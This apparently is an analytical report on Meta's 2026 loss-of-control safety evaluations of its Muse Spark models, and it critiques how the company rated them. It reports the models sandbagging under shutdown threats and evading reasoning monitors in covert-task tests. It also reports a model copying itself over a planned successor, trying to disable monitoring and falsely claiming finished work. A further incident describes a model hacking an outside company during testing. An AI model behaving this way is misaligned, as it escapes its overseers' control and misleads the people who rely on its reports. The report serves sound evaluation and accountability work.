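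The medal rate on MLE-bench may understate what Muse Spark can do. The model had up to 24 hours for each task but stopped after about four on average. Meta took this as a sign of limited independence, though different supporting software might have kept the model working for longer. Meta measured GPT-5.4 at 18.6% on the same tasks, while OpenAI had reported 23.3%, and Meta attributed the gap to supporting software. Even a gain of that size would leave Muse Spark far below 60%.

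AIRS-Bench gives a model 20 research problems and no starting code. Muse Spark beat the best published human result on five of them, the same number as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

On a plain reading, Muse Spark did meet the criterion for deception, which is a gap between its scores on a target test and a comparison test. When Meta told it to fail chemistry and biology questions but answer general knowledge questions normally, its score fell by about 32 percentage points on the first set and by less than half a point on the second.

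Meta then tested whether Muse Spark could deliberately underperform without getting caught, telling it to keep any mention of the plan out of its written reasoning. A second AI model that read the transcripts caught 91–94% of the successful attempts, with false alarms in under 5% of cases. This is good evidence that Muse Spark couldn't reliably hide deliberate failure, but the monitor depended on reading the model's reasoning, and Meta acknowledged that the monitor could miss a plan the model never wrote down.

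Meta used SHADE-Arena for the monitoring check. In this test, a model has to complete an ordinary task while secretly working on a hidden one. Muse Spark's success at the ordinary task fell from 81.7% to 49.2% when it also had a hidden task, often because it finished the hidden task and immediately submitted its work. When the monitor could read the model's reasoning as well as its actions, the model completed both tasks unnoticed less than 2% of the time.

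One result fits the rating less well. In a test from Google DeepMind, an email assistant has to leak confidential information by working out which messages nobody is monitoring. Muse Spark succeeded in 62% of runs, well above the human baseline. It was below the baseline in the three other challenges in that set, and Meta concluded that the results were further evidence that the model could not carry out covert tasks. That conclusion is fair for those three challenges but wrong for the email one.

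### Whether the model behaved differently in tests

All these scores are less useful if a model can detect that it is being tested. When Meta asked Muse Spark directly whether tasks were safety evaluations, it correctly identified 43% of the evaluations, and 66% of those about loss of control. In the weapons tests, its reasoning showed unprompted suspicion of being tested in at most 2.1% of samples.

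Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, got a very different result on its own alignment tests. It told Meta that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model Apollo had examined. The model's reasoning sometimes mentioned Apollo by name and gave the safety test as the reason for choosing the well-behaved option.

Meta found that the model expressed suspicion that it was being tested in 17.6% of samples from public benchmarks but only 1.0% from unpublished ones. Its training data may have included discussions of the public tests, or the unpublished ones may have been more realistic. Meta's headline finding is that recognising a test made a significant difference in three of 20 evaluations. But its detailed analysis covers ten, because the model showed no awareness of being tested in some of the others.

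In all three cases the model behaved better when it suspected a test. On a benchmark of questions that can't be answered from the information given, it correctly declined to answer 82% of the time when it suspected a test and 57% of the time otherwise. Meta warned that some other feature of the questions might explain both the suspicion and the better answers. The published comparison also leaves out the two benchmarks for which the framework gives limits, MASK and Agentic Misalignment, both of which are public.

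Meta also put pressure on the model without telling it to underperform. In the harshest version, testers told Muse Spark that Meta had terminated earlier models for showing too much expertise and would immediately shut down any model that exceeded safe levels. Its average score on the weapons questions fell by 3.6 points, with a significant drop in two of the six question sets. In 15% of samples, its reasoning included thoughts of hiding or limiting its abilities. In the mildest version, testers said only that Muse Spark was in a safety evaluation that would inform decisions about its deployment and development. Its average score still fell by 2.4 points, again with a significant drop in two of the six sets.

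Meta called this "emerging evidence of self-directed sandbagging", but wrote elsewhere in the report that it had not found sufficient evidence of spontaneous underperformance. The two statements are compatible only if "spontaneous" means that nobody has told the model it is in a safety evaluation. The mildest version told the model this but made no threat, and a model that works out for itself that it is being evaluated might underperform in the same way.

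### Self-copying in Apollo's tests

Apollo's most striking results concern the dangers for which Meta set no threshold. Apollo gave Muse Spark a goal and strongly encouraged the model to achieve it. The model then found company messages saying that its developers planned to shut it down and replace it with a successor, which was already running on a server that Muse Spark could reach. Muse Spark "often copied itself to the new server and replaced the successor model", but Meta gives no percentage.

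In a similar scenario, the model learned where to find the settings for its monitoring system and tried to switch the system off at what Meta called "significant rates". Apollo also ran tests without such strong encouragement, in which Muse Spark concealed or misrepresented something in 8% of runs on average. When given an impossible programming task, it falsely claimed to have finished in 30% of runs.

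Meta had good reasons not to treat the copying as a realistic escape. The scenario was simple and artificial, nobody was monitoring the model, and the testers had pushed it hard towards its goal. Copying a file to an open server in a simulation is also much easier than getting the weights out of Meta.

But Meta had said it set no threshold for replication because the tests were too immature, and it now had a test result for the first model it assessed under the framework. If Muse Spark had failed to copy itself even in these easy conditions, Meta could have set the risk aside. Because the model succeeded, the next step would have been a harder test with realistic security. Meta instead reported the result under "emerging outcomes", where it couldn't affect the rating.

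### The rating and the public claim

Meta justified the moderate rating by arguing that Muse Spark lacked the combination of abilities and tendencies needed for loss of control. It said the model was too weak at research to speed up AI development beyond what testers could follow, and could not reliably get past monitors. The model's tendencies were more worrying, but Meta judged them acceptable in a chat assistant released without the tools to act as an independent agent.

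Muse Spark narrowly passed one test of those tendencies. In Agentic Misalignment, a set of tests from Anthropic that includes the blackmail scenario, it took a harmful action in 47.7% of cases. Meta's limit is 50%, and the margin of error extends above it, to 52.5%. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 took no harmful actions. Meta published the limit on the day it launched the model, so it may already have known the score when it chose the limit. Nothing shows that Meta fitted the limit to the result, but outsiders would have more confidence in the limit if Meta had published it before the test.

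At the launch, Meta said publicly that its evaluations "confirm" that the model lacks the autonomous capability needed to pose these risks. This is a reasonable description of the research results, but it is too strong for deception, because Meta acknowledged in the report that a sufficiently sophisticated model could adjust its answers to make the whole evaluation look credible, and that behavioural tests alone could not rule this out.

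Applied literally, the framework's "cannot rule out" rule for evading detection would apply to every model, since no test can rule out perfect deception. Meta dealt with this by comparing Muse Spark's weapons scores with those of other models. Muse Spark's were about as high as its general ability would predict, which suggests that it wasn't hiding much ability. The check is sensible and probably enough for a model this limited, but the word "confirm" implies more certainty than Meta had.

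The public statement also covers only capability. It leaves out the report's findings that the model copied itself to another server in a simulation and tried to disable its monitors.

### Later Muse models

Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a version of Muse Spark in which several agents work together on a hard problem. Meta again rated the model's loss-of-control risk moderate or lower, but it didn't repeat the tests of AI research or monitoring. It argued that better reasoning wouldn't make the model a more capable agent while people could use it only through a chat window. The honesty score on MASK fell from 89.1% to 82.5%, still far above the limit.

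That reasoning works for the public product, but it is harder to reconcile with Meta's view in the framework that loss of control may be about as likely when only its staff can use a model. Employees may not be limited to a chat window, and a team of agents might do better at long research tasks than the single model Meta tested in April.

Muse Spark 1.1 needed a fuller assessment because Meta was giving outside developers access to a version that could use tools. Meta said in its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (9 July 2026) that it could not rule out high cyber risk before safeguards were applied. It kept the loss-of-control rating at moderate or lower.

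Harmful actions on Agentic Misalignment fell from 47.7% to 1.1%, and honesty on MASK rose to 95.7%. In April Meta had said it was working to reduce such behaviour before it released the model as an agent, and it apparently succeeded. Some of the improvement could come from the model recognising a well-known public test, as Muse Spark was prone to do.

Meanwhile, the model became much better at understanding its surroundings. Google DeepMind's situational awareness test puts an agent in a simulated computer system with unexplained obstacles, such as disabled tools, and measures how often it finds and overcomes them. In April, Meta cited Muse Spark's score of 29.3% as a reason to think the model couldn't interfere with monitors. Version 1.1 scored 55.1%, slightly above Claude Opus 4.8, and passed two of the four stealth challenges, up from one. On SHADE-Arena, it completed both tasks under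 monitoring only 6.8% of the time, so the moderate rating still had some support, but less than before.

In April, Meta described the self-copying in a separate section on emerging outcomes, but the July report has no such section. Version 1.1 was the first of these models that developers could connect to their own tools, so an updated result would have been more useful than the original.

| Model | Date | Safety report | Loss-of-control rating |
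|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Full report | Moderate or lower |
| Muse Spark Contemplating | June | Shorter report | Moderate or lower |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July | Full report | Moderate or lower |
| Muse Glimmer (open-weight) | August | Unclear | Unclear |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September | Unclear | Unclear |
| Muse Wonder | October | Model card, with a full report promised | Moderate or lower |

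The gap for Muse Glimmer matters most, because Meta can't take back an open-weight model. The earlier reports can't fill it, because in April and June Meta assumed that users had no access to the weights and so did not test what someone could do by training the model further.

Pogorelec reported in October that Meta had published a model card for Muse Wonder and had said a full safety report would follow "soon". Meta designed the model to keep working and try other approaches when it meets difficulties, while checking with users before important actions. This persistence is useful in an assistant, but it would also help an agent get around a restriction, so the full report matters more than it did for a chat model.

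Meta has only partly kept its promise of a model spec. It tested Muse Spark against what it called an internal behaviour specification, and in July it reported how closely version 1.1 followed a set of behavioural principles. It is unclear whether Meta has published the full specification. If it hasn't, outsiders can't judge whether the rules are adequate.

### The breach during Irregular's test

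On 5 August 2026, Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test. The Information had first reported the hack in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, which cited unnamed sources who identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1. One source said the model had changed the other company's internal systems. Nobody has publicly named that company.

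Meta blamed Irregular, the independent firm running the test. Gold reports in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* that, according to a Meta spokesperson, "a misconfiguration by Irregular" had given the model internet access. The model then exploited a security flaw in an outside service.

Irregular accepted that its test environment was at fault but played down what the model had done. Pardesi, Sultan and Dey reported that Irregular told Reuters the case involved no "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". They contrasted it with the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agent had reached the internet on its own through a previously unknown flaw.

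No independent investigation of the Meta breach appears to be public. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune that Meta promised a "full retrospective", but a web search did not find one. The available account therefore comes from the two companies responsible and a few anonymous sources.

It was clearly a testing failure. Someone left a connection open, and apparently nobody stopped the model before it reached a real company. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, told Osmonbekov that she was surprised by how long Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had taken to detect such behaviour, and that they hadn't monitored their models in real time.

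The breach also supports Meta's decision to treat the model as a possible cyber risk. But it doesn't show that Muse Spark 1.1 could break into a well-defended network, which is what Meta's first cyber outcome requires. Irregular's comment suggests that the flaw was an easy one.

Whether the incident was also a loss of control depends partly on the definition. Meta uses the term only for cases where people can't feasibly regain control, and here they evidently did. US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) saw it differently in a letter to Zuckerberg on 7 August, writing that the models in this and similar incidents had "independently planned and executed an attack" on a live system without specific instructions to do so.

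According to Blunt Rochester, the model was doing a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. It is unclear whether the model recognised that the outside company was not part of the exercise. If it did not, it was following its instructions but attacking the wrong target. If it did and carried on, that would be misalignment of the kind critics had warned about, even though a human error gave it the opportunity. Blunt Rochester asked Meta to provide the model's full reasoning, which could settle the question, by 7 September. No reply appears to be public.

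A threshold for loss of containment probably wouldn't have covered the breach. According to public accounts, Muse Spark 1.1 didn't copy its weights out of Meta, and it didn't acquire resources unless access to another company's systems counts as a resource. It also didn't need any special ability to leave the test environment, so evaluators could have judged it safe even after a good test of its escape skills.

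A rule about how tests are run would have been more useful. Before testers try a model's hacking skills with its safeguards reduced, Meta could require them to confirm that the environment has no internet connection and that someone can stop the run at once. This would protect outsiders whatever the model's rating. Blunt Rochester asked about such standards. She also asked how Meta tests for models that copy their weights or resist shutdown, dangers for which the framework sets no threshold.

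### Whether the rules have changed a decision

The fall in harmful actions between April and July is the best evidence that the new domain affects what Meta does. Meta found an unwelcome tendency, published it and largely eliminated it on that test before giving developers an agent. It also paid for outside testing that produced embarrassing results. A company that only wanted to justify its launches could have left much of this out.

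Safety testing also seems able to hold back part of a release. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), the company released the model on 2 September but withheld its most intensive reasoning mode until it had finished more safety tests. Meta expected the delay to be short but didn't say which risks it was testing for, so the delay is hard to connect to loss of control. The same is true of Zuckerberg's claim that Meta delayed Muse for several months.

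UNN's *Vulnerability was discovered in Meta's Muse AI agent before launch and hastily fixed* relays a 404 Media report that engineers found flaws in Muse weeks before its launch. The flaws could have let a user break out of the agent's isolated computer and reach confidential Meta databases. A source at Meta said that security staff had to fix them without delaying the launch. The flaws were in ordinary software, and Meta fixed them before the launch. But this kind of isolation also has to hold if the agent itself misbehaves, and by the source's account the launch date took priority.

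A sceptic would say that Meta has so far used the loss-of-control rules to explain decisions it would have made anyway. Every known model rating is moderate or lower. Meta published a limit that Muse Spark narrowly met, skipped the agent tests for Contemplating, and put the self-copying result where it couldn't count toward the rating. The rating stayed the same even when version 1.1 became much better at overcoming obstacles in its environment.

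That pattern would also appear if the models really were below the threshold, as they clearly were for research automation in April. The record is more consistent with Meta using the tests to guide its training than with Meta ignoring them. But the loss-of-control rating itself has not stopped or changed a release in any publicly known case, and it may not do so until Meta rates a model high.
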